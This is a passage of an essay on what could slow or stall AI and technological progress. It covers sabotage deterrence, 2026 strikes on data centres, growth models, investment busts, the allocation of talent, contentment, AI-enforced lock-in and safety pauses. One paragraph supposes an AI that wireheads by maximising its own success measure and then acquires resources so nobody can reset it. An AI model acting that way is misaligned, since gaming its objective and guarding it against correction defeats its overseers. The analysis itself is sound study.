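That makes it essential to know how close a rival is. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* points out that nuclear deterrence has a clear red line because everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, whereas no single event marks the approach of superintelligence. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says a government might miss the advance that gives its rival dominance, or mistake ordinary work for a threat and sabotage it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* adds that threats of sabotage may not be credible.

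Mowshowitz, in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, doubts that threats of sabotage would deter AI projects, because states have rarely risked war to prevent a future danger. North Korea correctly assumed that nobody would go far enough to stop it from building nuclear weapons. He also expects companies to keep backups, so a successful attack might gain only a few months. Sabotage by insiders would get harder as AI took over more of the work. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), deterrence would probably slow AI rather than stop it permanently, and if projects became very resistant to cyberattacks, only the threat of missiles would remain.

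In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply that the impulse to sabotage will exist whether or not anyone endorses it, so governments should channel it into something more stable. This is a fair answer to people who wish the threat did not exist, but it doesn't solve the problem of detection. Without reliable inspection, which a negotiated pause would also need, sabotage is likely to produce irregular interruptions rather than a stable stalemate.

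### Data centres became targets in 2026

Armies are already attacking data centres, though as part of ordinary wars. In March 2026, Iranian drones hit Amazon's cloud facilities in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Six months later, *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that the Bahrain region was effectively offline and that Amazon could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones. Most customers had resumed work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still copy. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion that year, mostly on new infrastructure.

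Russia struck data centres in Kyiv in two attacks a day apart in September, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). One company said it kept all its services running from backup sites, while the other had to shut its centre down, which interrupted several television channels.

Ukraine retaliated in October. Its drones hit three data centres belonging to the technology company Yandex within four days, including one that housed two of Yandex's three supercomputers. They then hit a centre belonging to Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, and one serving the social network VKontakte. ABC News' *Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers disrupt key services* (2026) reports that banking, online shopping and AI chatbots suffered lasting disruption. Most experts expected repairs to take months or even years, though the companies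 revealed little about the damage. Russia requires companies to keep their data within the country, so they were more exposed than Ukraine, which had stored critical data in allied countries.

The attacks support one claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors, that data centres are easy to damage. A drone carrying a fairly light load of explosives can do it. But Iran, Russia and Ukraine were all already at war, so the attacks are weak evidence of whether a state at peace would bomb a rival's AI project. The attacks also did not stop progress at the frontier. METR's estimate of the speed-up at Anthropic dates from seven months after the strikes in the Gulf.

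Chip supply has also been at risk. Chipmakers use helium, much of which comes from Qatar as a by-product of natural gas. *Taiwan's semiconductor sector enters 2026 helium crunch* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that Qatar provided nearly 88 per cent of Taiwan's rare-gas imports in 2025, up from 46 per cent four years earlier. War then disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz. CBS News' *It's not just oil* warned that shortages could cause problems for chipmakers, though this warning isn't evidence that they lost production. *US becomes top helium source for Taiwan, South Korea and Japan* (Wang, 2026) reports that by July the United States had become the leading supplier of helium and similar gases to all three.

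### When would the damage last?

Helium was replaceable because another country already produced it. Taiwan's most advanced chip factories would be much harder to replace, since they make a large share of the world's best chips and depend on thousands of experienced engineers. Destroying them would probably delay AI by years, but other countries could rebuild the industry if the engineers, the designs and the foreign equipment suppliers survived. If a wider war also killed or scattered the engineers and destroyed the suppliers, a generation might have to rediscover much of what they knew.

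AI could make technology harder to forget. A trained model is a file that anyone with a copy and enough chips can run, so bombing a laboratory wouldn't necessarily destroy the expertise of the AI systems doing research there. But every copy would need working chips and electricity. A society that relied on AI for most of its practical knowledge might recover quickly from losing a few data centres but slowly from losing the ability to make chips.

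A smaller conflict might change what AI is used for more than how fast it advances. Governments that feared attack would pay for weapons, hidden data centres and domestic chip factories, as the United States once paid for synthetic rubber. Some of that work would later be useful in peacetime, but judging by Field's bomber factories, much of it would not.

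## What happens when money, materials and talent go elsewhere?

Suppose a society permanently moves half of its research effort into something else, such as weapons, advertising or art. How much progress it loses depends mostly on where its researchers come from. Suppose also that λ is 1, so halving the effort initially halves the rate of progress, and that technology was growing by 1 per cent a year before the change.

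If people do the research, β is about 3 for the economy as a whole, so growth of 1 per cent a year requires the number of researchers to rise by 3 per cent a year. Moving half of them elsewhere cuts growth to 0.5 per cent at first. Growth then recovers, because the remaining researchers use up ideas more slowly while their number keeps rising by 3 per cent a year, but it takes 73 years to get back to 0.9 per cent. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) shows that the long-run level of technology depends on the share of people doing research, raised to the power λ/β, but that the long-run growth rate does not depend on this share. With λ/β at one third, halving the share multiplies the level of technology by 0.79, which leaves it about 21 per cent below its old path, or 23 years behind.

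If AI does the research, halving the effort halves k in Ord's equation. When dA/dt = kA, this permanently halves the growth rate of technology, A. When dA/dt = kA², it doubles the time left until A becomes infinite. In the table, A starts at 1 and, without the cut in effort, would have grown by 1 per cent a year at first.

| Model | After 100 years with all the effort | After 100 years with half | Lasting effect of the loss |
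|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers, β = 3 | 2.72 | 2.19 | 21 per cent lower, same growth rate |
| dA/dt = kA | 2.72 | 1.65 | Growth rate halved |
| dA/dt = kA² | infinite | 2.00 | Infinite after 200 years instead of 100 |

All three societies lose half their growth in the first year, so no one could tell from early measurements which had suffered most. The results differ because the supply of human researchers in the first model depends on births and hiring, which continue whatever happens to technology. In the other two, slower progress means fewer or worse AI researchers the following year, so the loss compounds. The remaining time also doubles in Ord's other equations that reach infinity, because every gain takes twice as long.

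If half the effort disappears for only ten years and then returns, technology in the two AI models falls exactly five years behind and stays there, because ten years at half speed produce the same progress as five at full speed. With human researchers, technology is 4.5 per cent behind when the ten years end and only 0.3 per cent behind 90 years later. A short interruption would therefore matter little in the long run to a society of human researchers, but a five-year delay could matter a great deal to a country whose rival was about to reach the steep part of a hyperbolic growth curve.

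These figures would be smaller if λ were below 1. With a λ of 0.5, half the researchers still make progress at 71 per cent of the old pace, because some of those who left were duplicating the others' work. The figures would be larger if the best researchers were the ones who left.

### How an investment boom collapses

Money can leave research much faster than people can retrain. Suppose AI companies keep chips in proportion to their business, and a fifth of those chips wear out or become obsolete every year. While the business grows by 50 per cent a year, the companies need 70 new chips for every 100 they own. If the business stops growing, they need only 20, so chip sales fall by 71 per cent even though customers are using as much AI as before. Economists call this effect, in which investment swings far more than demand, the accelerator. Chipmakers pay for much of their research out of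 sales, so research funding can fall too.

In Vinge's Age of Failed Dreams, customers stop buying more powerful computers because the software disappoints them. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, described an early version called "Legacy Software Forever". He proposed, half seriously, a counterpart to Moore's law in which the usefulness of the best possible software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If making computers a thousand times as powerful raises usefulness from 10 to 20, each further gain of 10 takes another thousandfold increase in power. Customers might reasonably decide that 20 is enough.

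In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge added that the resulting stall would be uneven. Data storage and other hardware with a simple, regular structure would keep improving longest. People would have superb entertainment and enormous databases, but not the software to make full use of the databases.

Scientists would still have plenty to discover during such a stall. Vinge quotes what he calls Edelson's law, that the number of important insights people fail to make is growing exponentially because knowledge accumulates faster than anyone can absorb it. If computers stopped improving, scientists might spend decades catching up. Programmers would also have time to rewrite a century of bad software, although Vinge plainly didn't believe they would do it.

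AI has lost much of its funding twice, in periods that people in the field call AI winters. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that the field had failed to deliver what its enthusiasts had promised, and support ended at most British universities. The American defence research agency DARPA also cut its AI spending in the mid-1970s. Money returned in the 1980s, when companies bought expert systems, which are programs that apply rules collected from human specialists, along with special computers to run them. The programs were expensive to maintain, and the market for the special computers collapsed in 1987 as cheaper ordinary computers caught up with them.

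The AI winters hurt AI researchers but did little to slow hardware. Chips kept improving because businesses and households kept buying computers for other purposes. A small group of researchers kept working on neural networks, the method behind today's AI, and by the time investors came back, those researchers had machines many thousands of times as powerful. A new winter might slow hardware more, because AI companies are now the main customers for the most advanced chips. If they stopped buying, chipmakers would lose the sales that pay for the next generation. That part of Vinge's mechanism is more plausible now than when he described it, even though AI software has succeeded.

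### Three trillion dollars of promises

According to IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026), a Chinese account of a count by Bloomberg, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle had committed to more than $3 trillion of future spending by the end of October 2026. Leases account for $1.3 trillion and other purchases for $1.9 trillion. Alphabet's share is over $1 trillion, nearly eight times as much as a year earlier. Meta has promised more than $800 billion, almost half of it for data centre leases that have not yet begun, with payments spread over as long as 30 years.

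Not all of this is for AI. Meta's figure includes its consumer hardware, and Alphabet's and Amazon's include fees for films and other content. The companies also report their commitments in different ways. Axios' *Why Big Tech's AI spending is bigger than you think* (2026) cites a separate Morgan Stanley estimate that seven companies have roughly $3 trillion of commitments that do not appear on their balance sheets, on top of about $770 billion in debts and leases that do. Morgan Stanley's total covers many of the same contracts as the earlier one, so adding the two would count those contracts twice.

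IT之家 reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means that they invest more cash than their businesses produce. Oracle was the first large technology company whose free cash flow turned negative because it was building AI data centres, and it doesn't expect positive free cash flow until 2028. Its capital spending was 174 per cent of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026, up from 47 per cent four years earlier, and its credit rating is one notch above junk (The Next Web, 2026).

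Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, compares the AI spending boom to the early years of the company's cloud business, when it invested long before customers arrived. That business now brings in more than $40 billion a quarter. The Next Web's *Big Tech holds nearly $2.4 trillion in spending commitments for AI* points out that the original investment was tiny by comparison. If it had failed, Amazon could have written off the loss and carried on. A mistake on the present scale would also hurt the builders, chipmakers, power companies and lenders that have signed contracts with the tech companies.

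Long contracts make a small slowdown less likely to interrupt investment, since a company that has promised to lease a data centre for decades must keep paying. But they make a large slowdown worse, because a company that can't pay has to borrow, sell assets or break its promises, and its suppliers may then be unable to keep theirs. Spending could therefore remain steady well after demand weakens and then fall suddenly.

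A bust can happen even when the technology works. Competition can pass nearly all the benefit of an invention to customers and leave investors with little. British railway shares lost more than half their value after the mania of the 1840s, but trains kept running on the several thousand miles of track that investors had paid for. Similarly, many American telecommunications companies went bankrupt after 2000, and the optical fibre they left behind later carried cheap internet video.

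Data centres are less durable. Their buildings and power connections should last for decades, but on the assumption above, four fifths of the chips would still be useful after one year of a slump and only a third after five. Anyone who wanted to use bankrupt companies' computers would have to act quickly. If they did, research might speed up for a while, because scientists who could not previously afford much computing power could rent it cheaply. Trained models would also survive the slump.

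A five-year slump that halved research would delay progress by two and a half years in either of the AI models at the start of this section. The delay would be longer if factories closed and experienced engineers left the industry, because rebuilding would take time even after the money returned. Slumps are therefore a good reason to expect interruptions. But the AI winters ended when the methods improved, and a lasting stall would require investors to stay away long after other people had found profitable uses for the technology.

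AI is currently drawing resources away from other fields. In December 2025 the memory-chip maker Micron announced that it would stop selling memory to consumers under its Crucial brand so it could supply larger customers, especially AI companies. AI is also drawing in talent and electricity. While this continues, AI may surge partly by taking chips and people that other fields would have used, and measuring only AI will overstate the gain to technology as a whole.

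### What clever people get paid to do

Clever and ambitious people do not always want to invent things. The economist William Baumol argued that every society has enterprising people, whom he defined as those who find ingenious ways to gain wealth, power and prestige. Whether they build better mills, sue their neighbours or raise armies depends largely on which brings the greatest rewards. Baumol (1990), in *Entrepreneurship*, called these activities productive, unproductive and destructive, respectively. Unproductive enterprise includes rent seeking, which means getting a larger share of existing wealth without creating more.

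His first case is ancient Rome, where an honourable man could get rich from land, moneylending or public office but lost prestige if he went into trade. Office was very profitable. Cicero, an honest governor by the standards of his time, earned 2.2 million sesterces from one province, and he thought 600,000 a year was enough to live in luxury. Roman writers told a story about a man who showed the emperor Tiberius unbreakable glass, hoping for a reward. Tiberius asked whether anyone else knew how to make it, and when the man said no, had him beheaded so that gold would not lose its value. The story may be invented, but none of the writers who repeated it wondered why the man had not looked for an investor instead.

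In imperial China, the surest route to wealth and rank was to pass examinations in subjects such as Confucian philosophy and calligraphy. During the Song dynasty, only a few hundred people passed every three years. Merchants could get rich, but the state might confiscate their property, so many spent their money on land and on preparing their sons for the examinations. In early medieval Europe, landless younger sons made their fortunes by fighting. People there invented a lot, but much of their effort went into stirrups, stone castles and crossbows.

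By the end of the eleventh century, towns had gained protection from arbitrary confiscation, and water mills were spreading across France and southern England. Cistercian monks became some of the keenest mill builders. They paid no tithes and few tolls, so they kept more of what they earned. They also sued readily, and tried to stop people nearby from using mills driven by animals. In another dispute, the owners of two dams on the same river sued each other repeatedly for more than a century, until one could no longer afford the court fees.

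Baumol admitted that none of this was conclusive, and he relied on historians for his facts. Some of the evidence now fits his argument less well. Archaeologists have found many more Roman water mills than historians of his generation expected, including a complex with sixteen wheels at Barbegal in southern France. Song China was one of the most inventive societies in the world, with movable type, gunpowder weapons and paper money, even while the examinations were attracting so many of its best minds. Perhaps China would have invented even more without the examinations, or perhaps a large enough society can lose many talented people to the bureaucracy and still have plenty left.

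One attraction of the theory is that governments could act on it. If growth slowed because talent went where the rewards are, governments can change the rewards, whereas nobody would know how to restore a spirit of enterprise that a society had mysteriously lost.

### Engineers and lawyers

*The Allocation of Talent* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1991) makes a similar argument mathematically. In its simplest model, everyone learns the previous period's best methods, and the most able entrepreneur then improves on them. If that person can make production 3 per cent more efficient, technology grows by 3 per cent per period. If the ablest people become tax collectors and the best remaining entrepreneur can manage only 1 per cent, technology grows by 1 per cent. Antoine Lavoisier, France's greatest chemist, did in fact earn his living mainly from collecting taxes.

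The ablest people go where a small advantage brings a large reward, which happens when they can apply their ability on a big scale and keep most of the proceeds. A surgeon can operate for only so many hours a day, while an inventor can sell the same idea to millions. But an official who takes bribes from a whole country also works on a big scale. Such rent seeking takes workers away from productive jobs, acts like a tax on producers, and lowers the average ability of the people left to invent.

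Murphy and colleagues also compared countries and found that those with a larger share of students taking engineering degrees grew faster, while those with a larger share studying law grew more slowly. This fits the theory, but it's weak evidence that engineers cause growth or that lawyers slow it. Students may choose engineering because they see factories opening. A government that favours industry might increase both the number of engineers and the growth rate. Degrees are also an imperfect guide to what people do afterwards. And lawyers may help growth, since a business may need them to enforce its contracts before it can risk investing. The Soviet Union trained enormous numbers of engineers and still stagnated, which suggests that what engineers work on, and for whom, matters at least as much as how many there are.

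The three economists concede that they exaggerate the difference between productive work and rent seeking. Financial traders, for example, help set accurate prices even if most of their profit comes from less skilful traders. The effect on growth is permanent in their model because they assume that a given level of ability produces the same percentage improvement forever. If ideas get harder to find, as in Jones's equation, moving talented people into tax collecting slows the growth of technology only for a time, though it leaves technology at a lower level than it would otherwise have reached.

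There is better evidence that the allocation of talent can have large effects. The share of American doctors and lawyers who were white men fell from 94 per cent in 1960 to 62 per cent in 2010. *The Allocation of Talent and U.S. Economic Growth* assumes that the distribution of innate talent for such jobs across groups changed little, and infers that many able women and black men had been working in the wrong occupations. It attributes between 20 and 40 per cent of the growth in market output per person over those fifty years to the better allocation of talent. The estimate depends on the model used, but even the lower figure is substantial.

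That gain cannot be repeated once the barriers have gone. Jones makes the same point about American growth more generally. He calculates that a growing population accounts for only about a fifth of growth since 1950, and that the rest came from better education, better allocation of talent and a rising share of people in research. These last three all have limits, so growth could slow markedly even if nobody diverts money, materials or talent.

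### Would machines waste their talent too?

Financial rewards can influence what an AI system does even if the system doesn't want money, because its owner decides what it works on. The owner may earn more from a lawsuit or a clever trade than from a discovery that competitors can copy.

Making such work cheaper may not free anything for research. The economist Gordon Tullock analysed contests in which each side's chance of winning is proportional to its effort. If two companies compete in this way for a prize worth $100 million, each does best to spend $25 million, or half the prize's value in total. Ten equal competitors would together spend 90 per cent of its value. These amounts do not depend on the cost of a unit of effort. If AI makes legal work a thousand times cheaper, the companies buy a thousand times as much of it, spend the same amount and have the same chance of winning as before.

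The value of the prizes still limits the total loss, and a society that grows richer through invention could afford many lawsuits. Diverting resources into these contests would seriously hinder progress only if the prizes grew at least as fast as the economy. That might happen after a singularity if control over land, energy or the law became the most valuable thing to own. Superhuman intelligence would then make the contests more sophisticated, but one side's gain would still be another's loss.

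### Minds with something better to do

Some writers expect progress to slow because successful minds will lose interest in it. Max More briefly raised this possibility in 1998, remarking that even if superfast minds could work on making themselves more intelligent, they might find other pursuits just as interesting.

In *The Coming of the Golden Age* (1969), the molecular biologist Gunther Stent argued that progress depends on a restless will to power, which people acquire when they grow up in an insecure world. As progress makes the world more secure, each generation of parents passes on less of this drive, until hardly anyone wants to struggle with difficult problems. Stent saw early signs of this in the beatniks and hippies. His historical model was Polynesia, whose people had been daring navigators and, in his telling, settled into a life of ease once they reached islands with abundant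 resources. In *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, Vinge compares the golden age he imagines to Stent's.

The evidence since 1969 has gone against Stent's theory. South Korea was poor then and spent well under 1 per cent of its income on research and development, but now it is rich and spends about 5 per cent. Comfortable countries employ far more scientists than poor ones, partly because research is a well-paid and respected job that people will do even if the rest of society isn't restless. Stent also thought that the great days of his own field were over, shortly before biologists learned to cut and splice DNA. His account of Polynesia owes a good deal to European fantasies about the South Seas.

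In 2006, the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller suggested that we have not met any aliens because intelligent species become absorbed in virtual pleasures and never get around to colonising space. Evolution gave us a taste for things that used to go along with survival and reproduction, such as sweet food, attractive faces and the respect of friends. Technology can imitate these things without providing the benefits that used to come with them, and the imitation is usually easier to produce. Miller noted that the great inventions of 1900 moved people and goods, while many of those of 2005 entertained people indoors.

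But spending on entertainment can also advance other technology. Gamers spent years paying for better graphics cards, whose chips could do huge numbers of simple calculations at once. In 2012 three researchers in Toronto used two of these cards to train the image-recognition program that started the present AI boom. Engineering work done for games had helped AI too. It's hard to tell in advance which diversions of money and talent will eventually help in this way, and some may never do so.

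In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom considers what people would do in a world where machines do everything better. They might seek pleasure, contemplate beautiful things, take part in traditions or set themselves artificial goals, as players do in a game. But Bostrom mostly imagines a civilisation that has already developed nearly every technology worth having. Its people turn to games because progress is complete, so the games do not explain why progress would stop early. Even before that point, humans could devote themselves entirely to art while machines continued the research.

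The machines themselves would have to lose interest for progress to stop. Boredom and contentment come from human evolution, and an AI system would have them only if its training produced something similar. A closer equivalent to Miller's virtual pleasures is what AI researchers call wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains. A machine that could alter its own measure of success might set it to the maximum and stop trying to do anything else. Or it might still want more computers and energy to make sure nobody ever turned the measure down, which would give it a strong reason to keep improving its technology.

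Status contests could absorb even more effort than the pursuit of pleasure, because not everyone can have high rank. If admiration went to whoever built the largest monument or composed the most intricate simulated world, each increase in ability would raise the standard for the next contest. But competition for status can also encourage discovery. Scientists compete to be first, and the United States went to the Moon largely to beat the Soviet Union. Such support can fade once the contest ends. NASA's share of the federal budget fell from about 4 per cent in the mid-1960s to about 1 per cent a decade later, after the race was over.

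Any of these interests could prevent an explosion only if research's share of effort kept falling as capability rose. Taking a large fixed share of effort away from research would only delay it. In the kA² example, if 99 per cent of effort went into games, A would still become infinite, but after 10,000 years instead of 100. If research's share halved every time A doubled, growth would be only exponential. If the share fell to a quarter with each doubling, A would grow linearly. Because Stent's theory has roughly this form, it predicts a real stall and needs much better evidence than a few examples of rich people choosing leisure.

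### Could a few enthusiasts keep progress going?

Even if nearly everyone stopped caring about progress, a small minority might not, and it could outgrow the rest. Suppose that 99 per cent of a civilisation's wealth belongs to people or machines who are content with what they have. The other 1 per cent belongs to a group that keeps inventing and reinvesting, and its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year. After 48 years, the group is as rich as everyone else combined. If its wealth doubled every year, it would catch up in less than seven years, and even a group that started with a millionth of the total would catch up in 20.

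Growth across the whole civilisation would start slowly and then accelerate. If the minority's wealth grew by 10 per cent a year, total wealth would rise by only 0.1 per cent in the first year. The overall growth rate would take 25 years to reach 1 per cent and another 23 to reach 5 per cent. A stall caused by contentment might therefore give way to rapid growth even if nobody changed their mind.

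Miller accepted a version of this reply. He expected people who resisted virtual pleasures to have more children and pass on their self-control and values, so that practical, conscientious families would eventually replace the rest. This is the strongest objection to any theory that comfort ends progress, because such a theory has to explain the behaviour of the least comfortable members of society as well as the typical ones.

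The reply can still fail, for example if the minority loses wealth faster than it gains it. If its wealth grows by 10 per cent a year but 12 per cent of the total then passes to heirs or successors who prefer to enjoy it, the minority's wealth shrinks by about 3 per cent a year. Success might make this worse, since the richest inventors would have the most to enjoy. A machine that could copy itself exactly, including its goals, would keep its descendants interested in inventing much more easily than a human family would.

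The fastest-growing minority might also have no interest in inventing anything. The Amish strictly limit the technology they use, yet their North American population of about 400,000 doubles roughly every 20 years because they have large families and most of their children stay in the community. Competition favours whatever groups spread most effectively, and invention is only one way to spread. Invention would give a group a large advantage if new technology gave access to energy and territory that others couldn't reach, but a much smaller one if everyone already had plenty.

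A lack of resources could stop the minority too. Its wealth can grow quickly only if it can buy, find or make more of what it needs. If the contented majority owned nearly all the energy and raw materials, refused to sell them, and had laws protecting its property, the minority would have a fixed supply of researchers and computers. If ideas also got harder to find as fast as they have in the American economy, with a β of 3, each doubling of technology would take eight times as long as the one before. Progress would nearly stop, however hard the minority worked. The minority could keep going if its problems were easier, or if its AI software improved enough to make up for the shortage of hardware.

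Some fields also need far more resources than others. A lone mathematician can make progress with very little equipment, but an advanced chip factory costs tens of billions of dollars and depends on thousands of suppliers. A minority with 1 per cent of the world's wealth today could afford the factory, while one with a millionth probably could not. The poorer group might have to spend decades building up wealth by ordinary means before resuming work at the frontier, and much of the necessary skill could disappear in the meantime.

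There may also be no minority that wants to continue research. Among eight billion people with different tastes, some will almost always want to try something new, but a trillion copies of one AI system might all have the same tastes. If a single system ran the world and lost interest in research, there might be no dissenting copy to continue it. The same would be true of a society that deliberately gave every new mind the same settled preferences. Separate civilisations around distant stars would restore some variety, unless the same system had founded all of them.

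If a curious minority exists and has enough resources and loyal successors, everyone else's contentment can delay its research but is unlikely to stop it. To stop it, the majority would have to act deliberately, for example by banning the research and enforcing the ban everywhere the minority could go.

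## Could a powerful society choose, or be made, to stand still?

People in power often have good reason to ban inventions, since a new technology can enrich their opponents or put their supporters out of work. Emperor Francis I of Austria, who died in 1835, reportedly rejected steam railways for fear they would bring revolution. Craftsmen's guilds across early modern Europe asked rulers to forbid machines that threatened their members' trades, and the rulers often agreed.

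The economic historian Joel Mokyr thinks this explains why technological leaders lose their lead. He named the pattern Cardwell's law after the historian Donald Cardwell, who observed in 1972 that no country stays highly inventive for long. *Joel Mokyr on Creative Forces and Cardwell's Law* (2012) quotes a 1993 essay in which Mokyr claimed that technology, unlike other sources of growth, does not run into diminishing returns. This claim is hard to reconcile with the fall in research productivity that Bloom and his co-authors later measured, but it explains why Mokyr looked for the causes of stagnation in politics.

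In *Technological Inertia in Economic History*, Mokyr argues that progress can stall because groups who expect to lose from an invention try to get the government to suppress it. Suppose a new loom saves a million customers £1 each and costs a thousand weavers £500 each. Society gains half a million pounds, but the customers hardly notice, while the weavers may be ruined and will petition the king. Progress itself adds to the resistance, because every invention that spreads creates a new group of people with skills and equipment to protect. Governments don't always give in. Britain sent some 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, who were breaking textile machines in the 1810s. Mokyr doesn't treat this resistance as a full explanation of stagnation either. He writes that in economic history there are "no necessary or sufficient conditions for anything".

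### One ruler or several

Mokyr (1994), in *Cardwell Law and the Political-Economy of Technological-Progress*, simulated this struggle. In the simulation, under fairly general conditions, an economy with no rivals eventually stagnates and never recovers. When several economies compete, progress continues, even though each would stagnate alone.

A simpler model with invented figures shows why. In each generation, the opponents of innovation have a 10 per cent chance of winning in any society that is still inventing. A stagnant society has a 20 per cent chance of reforming, but only if some rival is still inventing, because otherwise it has nobody to fear or copy. If all the societies start out inventive, this is how long it takes on average before they are all stagnant at once, which is permanent:

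| Number of societies | Average time until permanent stagnation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 generations |
| 2 | 26 generations |
| 5 | About 380 generations |
| 10 | About 67,000 generations |

Two rival societies are not much safer from stagnation than one, which matters because the United States and China build nearly all of the most advanced AI. The model also assumes that each society stagnates for its own reasons. If governments copied one another's bans, even ten societies might stagnate quickly.

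Competition between states can push a society to modernize, as it did in Russia. Russia had built few railways before the Crimean War of the 1850s and struggled to supply its army in Crimea. After losing the war, the government promoted railways and freed the serfs. Competition does not guarantee progress, however. Eighteenth-century India had many rival states but no industrial revolution.

### Did China turn its back on the sea?

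Between 1405 and 1433, the Ming dynasty sent seven fleets into the Indian Ocean under the admiral Zheng He. Some fleets carried more than 20,000 men, and some ships reached East Africa. Then the voyages stopped for good. In the popular version of the story, a single government threw away China's technological lead, which could not have happened in divided Europe. Columbus could ask the rulers of Castile after the king of Portugal turned him down.

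Historians have several doubts about this. The fleets were mainly displays of imperial power, along routes that merchants already knew, and they were very expensive. The Mongols were a more urgent problem, and captured an emperor in 1449. The government had also reopened the Grand Canal, so it could move grain to Beijing without using the sea. It had banned private overseas trade in 1371, before the voyages began, but smugglers kept trading and the government legalised much of the trade in 1567. The story that an official destroyed Zheng He's records to prevent further voyages is doubtful too. The court seems to have cancelled an expensive state programme, much as the United States did after the Moon landings, and Chinese technology did not stop advancing. The popular version is still right that no rival at sea gave the court a reason to change its mind.

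Japan is a better example of deliberate restraint. In the 1630s its government banned Japanese people from traveling abroad and restricted foreign trade to a few places. These rules lasted more than two centuries, until American warships arrived in 1853. They limited contact with foreigners but didn't stop change at home. Farming and commerce developed, and scholars studied Dutch books on medicine and astronomy.

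### Enforcement by machines

A world government would have no foreign rivals, but it could still fall to a mutiny or a quarrel over who should rule next. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year has about a 1 in 24,000 chance of lasting 500 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its annual risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that advanced AI could make lock-in possible, a state in which a regime, set of values or technology becomes very hard to change. A regime could store its aims in great detail, for example in an AI system that understood them, and keep exact copies in many places. AI would replace the officials and soldiers who might rebel, and it would not grow old. If one system behaved suspiciously, others could compare it with the stored original and reset it.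 The paper concludes that such a regime could pursue the same aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions, as long as its AI reliably did what its founders intended and no outside power could defeat it.

The copying part of the argument is strong. Suppose each copy of a rule has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and machines compare the copies annually and restore the version that most of them contain. With three copies, most would be corrupted in the same year about once in 330,000 years. With five, this would happen about once in 100 million years, and with seven, about once in 29 billion.

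This arithmetic holds only if the copies fail independently. If they all share a flaw, or if one attacker can reach them all, extra copies don't help. A perfectly preserved rule may also have no clear meaning in a situation the people who wrote it never imagined. The machines could ask a stored copy of the original AI to interpret it, but if the original was wrong, they would repeat its mistake forever. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, Holden Karnofsky named lock-in as a weak part of his argument that this century could shape the very long-run future, and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy".

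Even perfect lock-in would not necessarily stop technological progress. A regime that wanted to rule forever would have reason to do more research, so that it understood every weapon someone might use against it. It could let a few trusted machines invent things in secret and forbid everyone else from doing so. Technology would then keep advancing while daily life hardly changed. The regime would have reason to freeze research altogether only if it thought its own researchers were more dangerous than the gaps in its knowledge. That is most likely once most useful discoveries have already been made, when progress would be slow anyway.

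### Stopping for power and stopping for safety

People who slow technology down for the sake of safety, or to think about what kind of future they want, intend to start again, unlike a ruler who bans invention to stay in power. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The Center for AI Safety reports that over 50,000 people signed it, including five Nobel laureates. The AI Futures Project has proposed slowing research so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's prohibition has no target date and would continue for as long as scientists disagreed.

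The best argument for waiting is that people can recover from a delay but not from extinction. Bostrom made an extreme version in 2003. If civilisation could flourish for a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1 per cent of that time, so reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth the wait. This calculation gives full weight to people who do not exist yet. A delay could be much worse for people alive today. More than 60 million people die every year, so if advanced AI could prevent most of those deaths, hundreds of millions of people would die because of a ten-year delay.

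A future without advanced AI might also stagnate. If the population stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, progress will fade even if no one forbids it. Civilisation would remain exposed to nuclear war and engineered pandemics without the technology that might protect it. If those dangers had a 0.1 per cent chance of ending civilisation each year, the risk over a century would be about 10 per cent.

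This is a strong argument against giving up AI permanently, but a weaker one against a pause. Over twenty years, the same annual risk adds up to about 2 per cent. On this count alone, a twenty-year pause is worthwhile if it makes an AI-caused disaster at least two percentage points less likely. Whether it would do so depends on how well researchers could use the time. Some safety problems need years of thought, while others may be impossible to study until more capable systems exist.

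There is also a case for a permanent ban. Bostrom argued in 2019 that people might one day discover a technology that lets almost anyone destroy a city or cause a pandemic. Civilisation might then survive only if governments watched everyone very closely. But a government with that much power could use it to stay in office, and nobody would be able to correct its mistakes. A pause needs some of the same powers, including the power to send in inspectors and shut down data centres, so its supporters need to say in advance who can end it and what would persuade them to.

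### Restraint in 2026

Several people and organisations tried to slow AI down in 2026. In June the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them 19 days later, on 1 July. The legal publication *Lawfare* described the government's powers over model releases as a licensing system in practice, although the administration had disclaimed any licensing requirement in its executive order that month.

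On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that it did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Willison later counted 1,324 signatures, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter. By one estimate that Mowshowitz quotes, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google DeepMind. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the letter far too mild, because he expected security measures and oversight to be useless once self-improvement had really begun. Other critics saw it as a step towards international tyranny.

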